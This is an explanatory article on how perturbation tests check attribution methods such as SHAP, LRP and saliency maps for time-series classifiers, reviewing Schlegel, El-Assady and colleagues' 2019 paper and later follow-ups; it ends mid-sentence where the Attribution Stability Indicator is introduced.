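# Mennatallah El-Assady and Udo Schlegel on evaluating attribution methods for time series

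## Attribution methods and the problem of checking them on time series

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show why a trained model gave a particular output. Many of its tools are attribution methods, which score each input value, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a review, by its importance to one prediction. Researchers built the best-known attribution methods for images and text. In 2019 Udo Schlegel, Hiba Arnout, Mennatallah El-Assady, Daniela Oelke and Daniel Keim tried them on time series, which are measurements ordered in time. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, they asked whether the methods still pick out the values that a model relies on, and how to check this. They found that one method, SHAP, worked robustly for every model they tried, while several others did better with some network architectures than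 with others.

The paper takes up five pages in the workshop proceedings of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), and the authors call their experiments preliminary. Schlegel, El-Assady and Keim were then at the University of Konstanz, while Arnout and Oelke were at Siemens. They did not record who contributed which part. El-Assady later moved to the ETH AI Center and is now an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zürich, where she heads a laboratory for interactive visualization, according to her profile at the Swedish research network ELLIIT. In an interview with iMEdD, *Opening the "black box" with explainable AI*, she spoke of the need for explanations that are "both faithful and comprehensible". The 2019 paper is about faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model used.

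### One score for every time point

A time-series classifier assigns a class to a sequence of measurements ordered in time. FordA, a public dataset from a 2008 competition, poses a typical task. Each series holds 500 measurements of engine noise, and the model must decide whether part of the vehicle has a certain fault, according to the tutorial *Engine Fault Detection*. A Hugging Face model page, *Timeseries classification with a Transformer model on the Hub*, lists 3,601 series for training and 1,320 for testing, balanced between the normal and abnormal classes.

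One such series is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_{500})$, and the model's score for a class is $f(x)$. An attribution method returns a second list of the same length, $r = (r_1, \dots, r_{500})$, where $r_t$ is the relevance of time point $t$ to this one prediction. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by four of the five authors, gives the same count of 500 relevance scores for a series of length 500. A second recording from the same engine gets its own list, which may have little in common with the first. The usual display is a heatmap, which shows the series as a line on a background coloured by relevance.

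### How the methods arrive at their scores

The 2019 paper covers five methods. All of them return a list like $r$, but "relevance" means something different in each.

Saliency maps are the oldest and simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a weight tells how much its input matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score. So the relevance of a time point is

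$$r_t = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_t} \right|,$$

the sensitivity of the score to a tiny change at $t$. One backward pass through the network yields all 500 values. The trouble comes where the model's response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function with a single input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero. A saliency map therefore gives no relevance to the only thing the output depends on.

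Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids derivatives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output score itself and divide it among the neurons one layer down, then divide those shares again, until they reach the input. In the basic rule, neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each neuron $i$ below it

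$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. A neuron that supplied two thirds of the signal gets two thirds of the relevance. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all time points adds up to the model's score, and a negative share counts as evidence against the class. Bach and his co-authors worked on images; *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the same procedure to words.

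DeepLIFT, described by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares each neuron's activation on the real input with its activation on a reference, a neutral input that the user has to choose. It passes the differences back through the network so that the contributions of the inputs sum to the difference between the two outputs. This solves the problem with the flat function above, because with a reference of 0 the input of 2 gets the full credit of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference critical. For handwritten digits they used an image of zeros, because zero is the background colour, and for DNA they used the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. It is much less obvious what a neutral engine recording would be.

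LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off, records the model's output for each copy, weights the copies by their closeness to the original, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients are the relevance scores. The parts are words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image, and LIME switches the patches off by greying them out. A sensor signal does not come divided into such parts, so *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021), a paper El-Assady did not co-author, extended LIME with several ways of cutting a series into segments.

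SHAP takes its definition of relevance from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff fairly among players. In the version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the players are the input features, and a feature's relevance is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which one could reveal the features:

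$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ is a subset already known, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the values in $S$. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods whose scores add up to the output, only this one meets three conditions at once. One condition, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The exact sum runs over too many subsets to compute for a series with 500 time points, so users rely on approximations. One fits a weighted regression, and another uses DeepLIFT's backward pass. These approximations commonly assume that the features are independent, but consecutive readings from a running engine depend on one another.

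Later studies of time series add two more methods. Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and scores that part by how far the class probability falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this with a grey square on photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two inputs.

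These definitions can give different answers even for a fully understood model. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are 0 and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the input with the value 1, while the Shapley value credits half to each. The researchers concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". Someone who runs five methods on one engine recording may therefore get five different heatmaps, each correct by its own definition, and needs a criterion outside those definitions to choose among them.

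### Why inspection by eye fails on a sensor signal

People often checked attributions for photographs and text by looking at them. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, show a heatmap for a handwritten 3 that highlights the horizontal bar in the middle and the missing stroke on the left. Anyone who can read digits knows that these features distinguish a 3 from an 8, so the heatmap looks right. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, and so exposed a flaw that a reader can see without training in machine learning.

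If a heatmap colours measurements 212 to 219 of an engine recording red, hardly anyone can say whether that is sensible. Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues call time series "non-intelligible" data for this reason. Raw signals contain noise and sensor errors, and the boundaries between series are often arbitrary. Experts usually get their first insights only after transforming the signal, for instance into its frequencies, whereas the heatmap marks isolated time points without the context needed to interpret them. Domain knowledge helps, but it is not always available, and sometimes even the people who label the data do not know what distinguishes the classes.

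Inspection by eye has a weakness on images too, because it only shows whether a heatmap matches what a person would have looked at, and the model may have used something else. Samek and colleagues note that a heatmap represents the classifier's view, which need not match human intuition or even fall on the object in question. How plausible a heatmap looks therefore doesn't establish whether it is faithful to the model. In their 2019 paper, Schlegel, El-Assady and their colleagues object that most XAI methods depend on visual interpretability for their evaluation. Time series mostly lack this interpretability, so they wanted a test that a computer could run without anyone judging the heatmap.

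### The pixel test and what has to change

Image researchers already had such a test. If a method has found the pixels that matter, destroying those pixels should damage the prediction more than destroying others. The 2019 authors cite Zeiler and Fergus for the idea. In one photograph, Zeiler and Fergus covered a Pomeranian's face with a grey square. The probability of the correct breed dropped sharply, and with a ball still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

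Samek and colleagues turned this into a measurement. They sort the regions of an image by relevance, replace the most relevant one with random pixel values, record the class score, move on to the next region, and so on. The faster the score falls, the better the heatmap. Their summary number is the average fall over $L$ steps,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

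where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and the angle brackets denote the mean over all images. In their experiments each region was a block of 9 by 9 pixels, and 100 replacements changed 15.7% of the image. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the random replacement ten times. They also ran the procedure with the regions in random order, and that comparison turned out to matter. LRP beat the random order on all three collections, but heatmaps from plain gradients did worse than random on one of them. Without the comparison, the fall in score that the gradient heatmaps produced might have passed for a success.

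This way of judging an attribution method is called perturbation analysis, where a perturbation is a deliberate change to selected input values. It can be applied to time series as well as images. For example, one could rank the 500 time points of an engine recording by attribution score, set the top fifty to zero and check whether the classifier still gives the right answer. Schlegel, Arnout, El-Assady, Oelke and Keim had two reasons for going beyond this procedure.

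The first problem is choosing the replacement value. Blanking out a pixel is supposed to remove information, and on many images it roughly does, because a black image contains no object to recognise. In a time series, zero can be a meaningful value. It may mean a closed valve on a flow meter or the onset of frost on a thermometer. A model that has learned to treat such readings as a warning would respond to the zeros inserted during the test, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the attribution method had found something important. The opposite error is also possible. Engine noise constantly swings around zero, so setting a point to zero may hardly change the signal. Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues still describe a value without information as hard to find for time series, partly because the data often have no fixed limits, whereas a pixel ranges from black to white. DeepLIFT's reference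 input and the baseline of integrated gradients raise the same difficulty, so it can affect both the explanation and its test.

The other reason is that neighbouring time points depend on each other. A heartbeat or a knocking engine forms a shape across many measurements. If the test changes one measurement and leaves its neighbours alone, most of the shape survives, and a relevant time point can look irrelevant. The change may also leave a sudden spike that no real engine produces, and the model may react to the spike. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this worry about images in 2017, warning that a score may drop simply because the altered picture resembles nothing in the training data. Pixels also depend on their neighbours, which is a good argument for replacing whole blocks, as Samek and colleagues did. But a block of random pixels ignores order, and in a time series the order of the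 values carries much of the information. In 2019, Schlegel, El-Assady and colleagues therefore kept the basic procedure and tried four perturbations, two that change single time points and two that change a whole stretch of the series, each against a control that alters randomly chosen points.

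## How the perturbation tests work

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues at Eindhoven credit the 2019 paper with the first use of perturbation analysis on time-series classifiers. The procedure needs a trained model, a test set and an attribution method. Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues divide it into three stages.

### Three stages and a pass condition

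In the first stage, the model learns from the training data and then classifies the test data. The baseline accuracy is the share of test series it classifies correctly. After this stage, the model stays fixed and only the test data change.

In the second stage, the attribution method computes a relevance score $r_t$ for every time point of every test series. The test then changes every point with $r_t > e$, where $e$ is a threshold. The paper's example for $e$ is the 90th percentile of the scores in that series, which selects the roughly 50 most relevant measurements in a FordA recording. The selected positions differ between recordings because each has its own scores. If LRP gives a point a large negative score, as evidence against the class, that point stays unchanged because the rule selects only the highest scores.

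In the third stage, the same model classifies the altered test set, and the tester measures accuracy again. The accuracy drop is the decrease from the baseline. For the control, the authors replace the relevance scores with random ones and change the same number of points in the same way. With five attribution methods, one random control and four perturbations, a model classifies 24 altered versions of each test set.

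An attribution method passes if

$$\mathrm{qm}(x) \;\ge\; \mathrm{qm}(x^{\text{random}}) \;>\; \mathrm{qm}(x^{\text{relevant}}),$$

where $\mathrm{qm}$ is the quality measure, here accuracy, and the three terms stand for the original test set, the one with random changes and the one with changes at the relevant points. (The authors print the condition three times. In the first version the random term stands on both sides of the strict inequality, an obvious slip.) Suppose a model classifies 90% of the original recordings correctly, 80% after random changes and 60% after changes at the relevant points. The method passes. If random changes also bring accuracy down to 60%, the method fails, even though its own changes cost the model thirty percentage points. The first inequality allows equality because random changes may well hit points that the model ignores.

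The condition sets no minimum gap between the two altered test sets, and the authors do not report how many times they drew the random points, so a narrow pass could be due to chance.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it changes only when the model assigns a series to a different class. If the model's confidence in the right class falls from 99% to 55% on a two-class task, accuracy stays the same. A perturbation can even raise accuracy by moving a misclassified series into the correct class. In *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) later argued that measuring a change of class is sometimes not enough, and they added the shift in the predicted probabilities.

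Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, make a different criticism of the 2019 test, which changes a fixed share of the points at once and measures the effect once. Samek and colleagues had altered an image region by region and tracked the class score as it fell. Measuring once saves computation, but it misses fluctuations in the score that could reveal an unsuitable perturbation or a wrong ranking of the points.

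### Zero, inverse, swap and mean

Two of the four perturbations change only the selected point. Zero replaces $x_t$ with 0, and inverse replaces it with its distance from the highest value in the series:

$$x_t' = 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_t' = \max(x) - x_t .$$

Swap and mean use the selected point as the start of a stretch of $n$ points. Swap reverses the stretch,

$$(x_t, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+n-1}) \;\to\; (x_{t+n-1}, \dots, x_{t+1}, x_t),$$

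and mean replaces every value in it with the average of the stretch,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} x_{t+j}.$$

In the control for the swap and mean tests, the stretches start at random positions. The authors also tried setting the whole stretch to zero but report no separate results for it.

A series of ten points shows the differences, with the 90th percentile selecting exactly one point. Suppose the attribution method gives the highest relevance to the third point, which has a value of 0.6 and lies on the way up to a peak, and the stretch is three points long.

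| Perturbation | Series |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.2, **0.6**, 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Zero | 0.1, 0.2, **0**, 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Inverse | 0.1, 0.2, **0.4**, 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Swap | 0.1, 0.2, **0.4, 1.0, 0.6**, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.1, 0.2, **0.667, 0.667, 0.667**, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 |

The zero perturbation creates a dip in the rising edge. The inverse perturbation hardly changes the edge, since the series still climbs from 0.2 through 0.4 to 1.0. Both leave the peak intact, and Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues added the swap and mean perturbations because of this weakness in single-point changes.

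Swap reverses the order of the values in the stretch but keeps the values themselves, and so their average. If accuracy falls more than it does after random reversals, the model was probably relying on the order of the values near the relevant points, for instance on a slope. Mean flattens the stretch to its average, so a model that relies on a peak or a dip should lose accuracy. A model that relies only on the signal being high around this time should stay accurate under both perturbations. Swap doesn't change a symmetrical peak such as 0.4, 1.0, 0.4, so it can't show whether the model relies on one. Both perturbations start at the selected point and leave earlier values unchanged, such as the climb from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example.

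The example also shows a weakness in the random control, which matches the number of changed points but not the size of the changes. Inverse moves a value by $|\max(x) - 2x_t|$, which is only 0.2 for the selected point. For a randomly chosen point in this series the average is 0.64, more than three times as much, because most of the values are low and inverse sends them close to the top. Zero has the opposite effect, moving the selected point by 0.6 and a random one by 0.3 on average. An attribution method that favours middling values is therefore less likely to beat the control under inverse than under zero, whether or not it has found what the model uses. The 2019 paper does report that random point changes alone reduced its models' accuracy considerably, and it uses this to argue for swap and mean.

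### What the formulas do to real recordings

All values in the example lie between 0 and 1, but most of the 2019 data don't fit that range. Nine of the ten datasets come from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series for testing classifiers. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues explain in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) that the older datasets are standardised, so each series has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The datasets added in 2018 are raw where possible. Standardising removes differences unrelated to the class, such as how close the camera was to the person being filmed.

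In a standardised series, zero is the average value. This weakens the authors' warning that a zero might signal an anomaly, since a closed valve that read 0 in the raw data would have a different value after standardisation. But even the average value is not neutral for every model. Baer and colleagues point out that a classifier may have learned to associate such values with one of the classes.

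A later experiment confirms that zero and the average are interchangeable here. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) counted how many series changed class under 16 perturbations. Replacing single points with zero gave the same counts as replacing them with the "local mean" for all seven attribution methods on all three datasets. Filling a whole stretch with zero also gave the same counts as filling it with the local mean, which is odd because the average of a short stretch is rarely exactly zero. The code probably filled the stretch with the average of the whole series, although the 2019 paper defines the local mean as the average of the stretch.

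Inverse is more problematic because it can produce values above the series' maximum. In a standardised series with a maximum of 3, for example, a point at −1 becomes 3 − (−1) = 4. This happens to every negative value, which means about half the points in a signal that swings evenly around zero. The formula mirrors a series within its own range only if the lowest value is zero, as it is in the ten-point example. On standardised data, inverse therefore partly tests how the model reacts to values absent from its training data. Šimić and colleagues, who used the same formula, advise against inverse as a default because it performed very poorly in some of their cases.

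The random control partly guards against this. If strange values make the model fail wherever they appear, accuracy also collapses under random changes, so the attribution method gets no credit. But then the test can't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

The results of swap and mean depend heavily on the length of the stretch, which the 2019 paper does not report. The paper also does not explain what happens when two stretches overlap, which must be common because relevant points are often next to each other. Suppose the fourth point of the example, the peak of 1.0, is selected as well as the third. If the code reverses one stretch and then the other, points three to six become 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0. If it copies the values for both reversed stretches from the original series, they become 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0, so swap has removed the value 0.6 instead of only changing the order.

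Overlaps also make the comparison with the control unfair to the attribution method. If fifty selected points lie side by side in an engine recording and each starts a stretch of ten, the stretches together cover 59 measurements. Fifty random starting points are scattered, so their stretches cover about 325 of the 500 measurements. The control would then alter more than five times as much of the signal as the attribution method does. A pass under swap or mean may therefore be stronger evidence than it seems, and a failure weaker evidence. Without the stretch length, nobody can tell how large the effect was in 2019.

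Later experiments were more explicit. Schlegel and Keim fixed the length at 10% of the series. Šimić and colleagues cut each series into consecutive regions of 2.5% or 10% of its length and gave each region the average relevance of its points. They then perturbed whole regions, which rules out overlaps.

### The 2020 preregistration

A year after the first paper, four of its five authors (all but Arnout) set out to repeat the test on a much larger scale. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (Schlegel, Keim and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan. They wrote it for a workshop on preregistration at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers submit such a paper without experimental results, reviewers judge its arguments and design, and the researchers carry out the protocol after acceptance, as the organisers explain in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration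 experiment*. The organisers hoped this would stop negative results from going unpublished.

The team asked which attribution methods can be applied to time series and what adjustments they need, how strongly the attributions reflect the model's predictions, and which method performs best for each task. They also wanted to know whether SHAP would perform best again.

They planned seven perturbations. Three change single points to zero, to the inverse or to the mean of the whole series. Four change an interval by setting it to zero, inverting each value, reordering it or replacing it with its own mean. The interval now surrounds the point that the attribution method marked as relevant instead of starting there, so it includes the run-up to a peak. However, reversing or averaging the interval can leave that point unchanged. In the ten-point example, the interval around 0.6 is 0.2, 0.6, 1.0.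 Reversing it leaves 0.6 in the middle, and its mean is also 0.6.

The plan also replaces the single threshold with three ways of selecting points, after rescaling the scores of each series:

- the top 5% of the points, which is 25 in a FordA recording;
- all points above $\max(r) - 0.1\,(\max(r) - \mathrm{mean}(r))$, so with a maximum of 1 and a mean of 0.2, all points above 0.92;
- all points above a fixed value such as 0.8.

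Taking the top 5% always selects the same number of points, however flat the scores are. The other two rules select few points if a handful of scores are much higher than the rest. When the scores of a long series follow a normal distribution, the relative threshold is far stricter than the 95th percentile, although Schlegel, Keim and colleagues expected the two to coincide. Among 500 such scores, the highest is typically about three standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is about 2.7 and only one or two points exceed it.

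Each selection gets three random controls, one with the same number of points, one with 10% more and one with 10% fewer. The evidence for an attribution method is stronger if its changes do more damage than random changes to a larger number of points, rather than only more than random changes to the same number. With seven perturbations, three selection rules and four versions of each (one guided by relevance, three random), every attribution method produces 84 altered test sets per model and dataset.

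The team planned to test 15 attribution methods on six types of neural network, including recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, across three tasks: classification, forecasting and regression. With the seven perturbations, that makes at least 1,890 combinations. For classification, they planned to use the 128 datasets of the UCR archive. Where training was quick enough, they would train ten models from different random starting points and average the scores, which would have made a pass by chance less likely. For tasks with numerical outputs, they chose the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth. A good model has a low error, so the pass condition has to be reversed for these tasks, but they print it unchanged.

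They also planned to add ROAR (remove and retrain), an image benchmark by Hooker and colleagues. It retrains the model on the altered data before measuring accuracy, so that the inserted values are no longer new to the model. Schlegel, Keim and colleagues note that training a large model twice can take days or weeks.

The full results appear never to have been published. The proceedings volume, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, does not contain the study. Schlegel's publication list at DBVIS, the Konstanz research group, runs to 2025 and includes the 2020 plan but no paper with its results. In *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator*, Schlegel and Keim write that the added perturbations led to "a more comprehensive evaluation of fidelity", but for this they cite the preregistration, which contains a protocol and no measurements.

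Schlegel and El-Assady took part in a later benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), but that is a separate study. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations*, written by Schlegel and Keim without El-Assady or Oelke, comes closest to the promised experiment. Six of its 16 perturbations come from the 2020 plan. It covers seven of the 15 attribution methods or close variants of them, and tests them only on convolutional networks and three classification datasets. It includes no forecasting or regression, and no randomly chosen points for comparison.

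## Which methods passed in 2019 and in a 2023 follow-up

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues ran their test on ten datasets, nine from the UCR archive and one of heartbeats. They trained a small convolutional network, which detects local shapes by sliding short filters along the series, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the series one measurement at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones. They trained both for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. Where the papers behind the datasets provided one, they also used a model based on ResNet, a deeper convolutional design with shortcuts between layers. The ResNet figures may therefore rest on fewer datasets than the others, so comparing accuracy drops across model types is risky.

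### SHAP's lead in 2019

The authors found SHAP robust throughout. DeepLIFT and LRP did well on the convolutional network, and saliency maps did well on the LSTM. LIME did worst, probably, they thought, because a time series has so many inputs. This is plausible, since LIME's linear model can have 500 coefficients for an engine recording, and determining them all takes at least 500 altered copies of the recording.

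The paper does not report each method's margin over the random control, but readers can calculate it by subtracting the random row from the method's row. SHAP is the only method with a positive margin in all twelve combinations of model type and perturbation.

SHAP passes most narrowly, by 0.01, under the inverse perturbation on the convolutional network. Random changes reduced that network's accuracy by 0.45, as much as the changes guided by DeepLIFT and more than those guided by LRP. (The paper doesn't make clear whether 0.45 means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. A model that started at 90% would end at 45% on the first reading and 49.5% on the second.) DeepLIFT and LRP, which the authors single out as strong on this network, therefore both fail this test, probably because inverse creates values outside the range of a standardised series. Swap and mean separate the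 attribution methods from the random control more clearly, which supports the authors' case for changing whole stretches.

Saliency maps do badly on the ResNet models, although someone who had seen only the LSTM results would have recommended them. In three of the four ResNet tests, changing the points they mark does no more damage than changing random points, and sometimes less.

The oddest result is DeepLIFT's on the LSTM, where the accuracy drop is 0.00 under all four perturbations. The paper does not explain this. SHAP's score on the LSTM was not zero, so the cause cannot be that the model assigns every series to the same class, since no perturbation could then change its accuracy. Schlegel and colleagues discuss such models in their 2020 plan and call them flawed.

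A technical failure seems more likely, because a method that had merely ranked the points badly would normally have changed at least a few predictions. An LSTM controls its memory with gates, which multiply one signal by another. According to the documentation of kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the software from the method's inventors, DeepLIFT was not designed for such multiplications. If the 2019 code returned the same score for every time point, the 90th percentile would equal that score. No point would lie above the threshold, so the test would leave every series unchanged, and the four zeros would not measure how well DeepLIFT explains an LSTM.

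SHAP won all twelve comparisons. If it were no better than random and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in 4,096 tries. But they are not independent, because the four perturbations on a given model use the same relevance scores. In the worst case there are only three comparisons, one per model type. A useless method would win all three one time in eight, and the chance that at least one of five useless methods did so could be close to one half. The probability of a result like SHAP's arising by chance lies somewhere between these extremes, but the paper reports no error bars, repeated training runs or results for single datasets that would show where. Each average covers ten datasets, so a few with very large drops could also account for a win.

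A ranking of attribution methods on one trained network may not hold after retraining. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained 90 convolutional networks on heartbeat recordings, ten for each of nine diagnoses. The ten differed only in their random starting weights, and the networks predicted all the diagnoses very well. But when one attribution method explained the same heartbeat in two of these networks, the heatmaps often disagreed. For most methods the average correlation lay between 0.41 and 0.65, with extremes of 0.29 and 0.82. This does not necessarily mean the methods are wrong, because equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of a heartbeat.

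Arends and colleagues also ran a perturbation test, replacing the highest-scored 30% of each heartbeat in steps of 1%. They measured the effect by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input, lowered the area to about 0.50. Plain saliency, gradient-times-input, and a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT lowered it to about 0.65. Two other methods based on Shapley values were not among the best performers. On these networks, SHAP's success therefore depended on the approximation used. Saliency did far better than it had on the ResNet models of 2019, although Arends and colleagues also used a ResNet.

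### Sixteen perturbations in 2023

In their 2023 study of 16 perturbations, Schlegel and Keim hypothesized that SHAP or one of its variants would again perform best. They dropped LIME and LRP and tested seven methods: saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and three approximations of SHAP. Of these approximations, KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression, DeepLIFTSHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward pass, and GradientSHAP uses gradients.

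Nine of the 16 perturbations change single points, and the other seven change a stretch around a point. The replacement values include zero, the inverse, the mean, the highest and lowest values in the whole dataset, random values between those limits, and values outside the range of the data (out-of-distribution high and low).

Schlegel and Keim also changed the scoring. They counted the series whose predicted class flipped, instead of measuring accuracy after altering a fixed share of the points. They first altered the points above the 99th percentile of relevance, then those above the 98th, and so on down to the 25th, and recorded when the class flipped. In an engine recording of 500 measurements, the first step changes five points and the last changes 375. A series that flips at the last step adds as much to the total as one that flips at the first.

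Besides FordA, Schlegel and Keim used FordB, which also contains engine noise in two classes, and ElectricDevices, which has shorter series of 96 points in seven classes. They trained simple convolutional networks for 500 epochs, and the networks overfitted badly. The FordB network classified 99% of its training data correctly but only 70% of the test data, where guessing would get about half right. For ElectricDevices the figures were 94% and 64%. Schlegel and Keim deliberately counted flips on the training data because they wanted to find out what shortcuts the networks had learned, and they considered the overfitting an advantage for this. The counts therefore describe how networks treat series they have largely memorised.

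The table gives the flips for some of the most telling perturbations, with the highest count in each row in bold.

| Dataset and change | Saliency | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Occlusion | Gradient-SHAP | DeepLIFT-SHAP | Kernel-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (3,601 series), points to zero | 1,744 | 1,746 | 1,743 | **2,029** | 1,746 | 1,744 | 1,743 |
| FordA, stretches to out-of-distribution low | **2,088** | 1,768 | 1,804 | 1,639 | 1,876 | 1,870 | 2,049 |
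| FordB (3,636 series), stretches to zero | 3,425 | 2,903 | 2,558 | 1,557 | 2,535 | 2,328 | **3,472** |
| ElectricDevices (8,926 series), points to dataset maximum | 8,627 | 8,844 | 8,884 | 5,606 | 8,861 | 8,591 | **8,906** |
| ElectricDevices, stretches to dataset mean | 8,451 | **8,874** | 8,865 | 5,182 | 8,749 | 8,831 | 8,687 |

Schlegel and Keim conclude that KernelSHAP gives the best attributions and that saliency is a good substitute when time is short. KernelSHAP is slow, and its scores can vary between runs because it relies on random sampling. Their full tables support this ranking less firmly than the summary suggests. KernelSHAP leads outright under only one of the 16 perturbations on FordA and two on ElectricDevices, where DeepLIFT leads under seven. Some of DeepLIFT's wins are duplicates, though, because the zero and local-mean perturbations gave identical counts. FordB is the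 dataset where KernelSHAP does consistently well. It comes first in all seven tests that change stretches of a series, and saliency comes second in each, never more than 53 series behind.

The tables also don't show that SHAP methods in general are a good choice. GradientSHAP, DeepLIFTSHAP and KernelSHAP all approximate the same quantity, but when stretches of FordB recordings are set to zero, the first two flip the predictions for roughly a thousand fewer series than KernelSHAP, and both do worse than plain DeepLIFT. KernelSHAP's good results are hard to reconcile with the 2019 explanation for LIME's failure, since KernelSHAP too fits a regression to altered copies of the series and should do poorly when there are many inputs.

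Occlusion is the most erratic method. On FordA, it comes first under six perturbations, all of which insert zero or some average, and last under the other ten. On FordB, the other engine dataset, and on ElectricDevices, it comes last under all 16, including zero. Occlusion computes its scores by covering up parts of the input, which might help it in tests that do something similar, but any such advantage on FordA did not carry over to the other two datasets.

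The single-point tests on the engine data hardly distinguish the remaining methods. Except for occlusion, every count for FordA is between 1,743 and 1,746. Many of the counts for both engine datasets are near half the series because the perturbations mostly flipped one of the two classes. The scoring also makes ties more likely. Any two selections of 375 points out of 500 share at least 250, so even very different attributions lead to similar changes by the last step. Measuring how soon each series flipped would better test the ranking of the top points. Schlegel and Keim plot this on "perturbation analysis cards", one-page summaries of each experiment, but don't include it in the tables of flip counts.

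Those cards weaken two of the headline results. Saliency's 2,088 flips on FordA came after many points had changed, and from values outside the range of the data. Schlegel and Keim compare this to an adversarial attack, an input built to fool a model, and say it does not reveal how the network makes decisions on the data they care about. KernelSHAP's 3,472 flips on FordB also required changes to a large part of each recording, which Schlegel and Keim call unwanted. They saw no such problem on ElectricDevices.

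The greatest weakness is the lack of a control that selects points at random. The rows labelled "Random" in the published tables refer to random replacement values at the points an attribution method selected. Without the control, readers cannot tell whether KernelSHAP's 95% on FordB is excellent or no better than a random selection would achieve.

Stretches that start at scattered points alter much more of a recording than overlapping ones do, so a method whose high scores are scattered by sampling noise could do more damage than one that correctly marks a single compact shape. KernelSHAP is the method most exposed to such noise, and on FordB it leads when the test changes stretches but has no clear lead when it changes single points. This doesn't prove that scatter explains the result. A random control would have settled the question, and the 2020 plan had called for three such controls.

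Schlegel and Keim's more cautious conclusion holds up better. The best attribution method changes with the perturbation, so they advise using several perturbations and combining the results. Šimić and colleagues reached the same view in 2025 after testing 12 attribution methods with 23 perturbations on five network architectures. No attribution method or perturbation was best throughout, and the right perturbation depended on both the data and what the model had learned.

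### The Attribution Stability Indicator

If 1,743 flips look the same for five methods, one can count something other than flips. Later in 2023, Schlegel and Keim proposed the Attribution Stability Indicator (ASI), which also asks how little the series had to change. They reasoned that a good attribution lets the tester flip the prediction with a small, well-aimed change, whereas a poor one requires wrecking the series. The ASI for one series $x$ with attribution $r$ is

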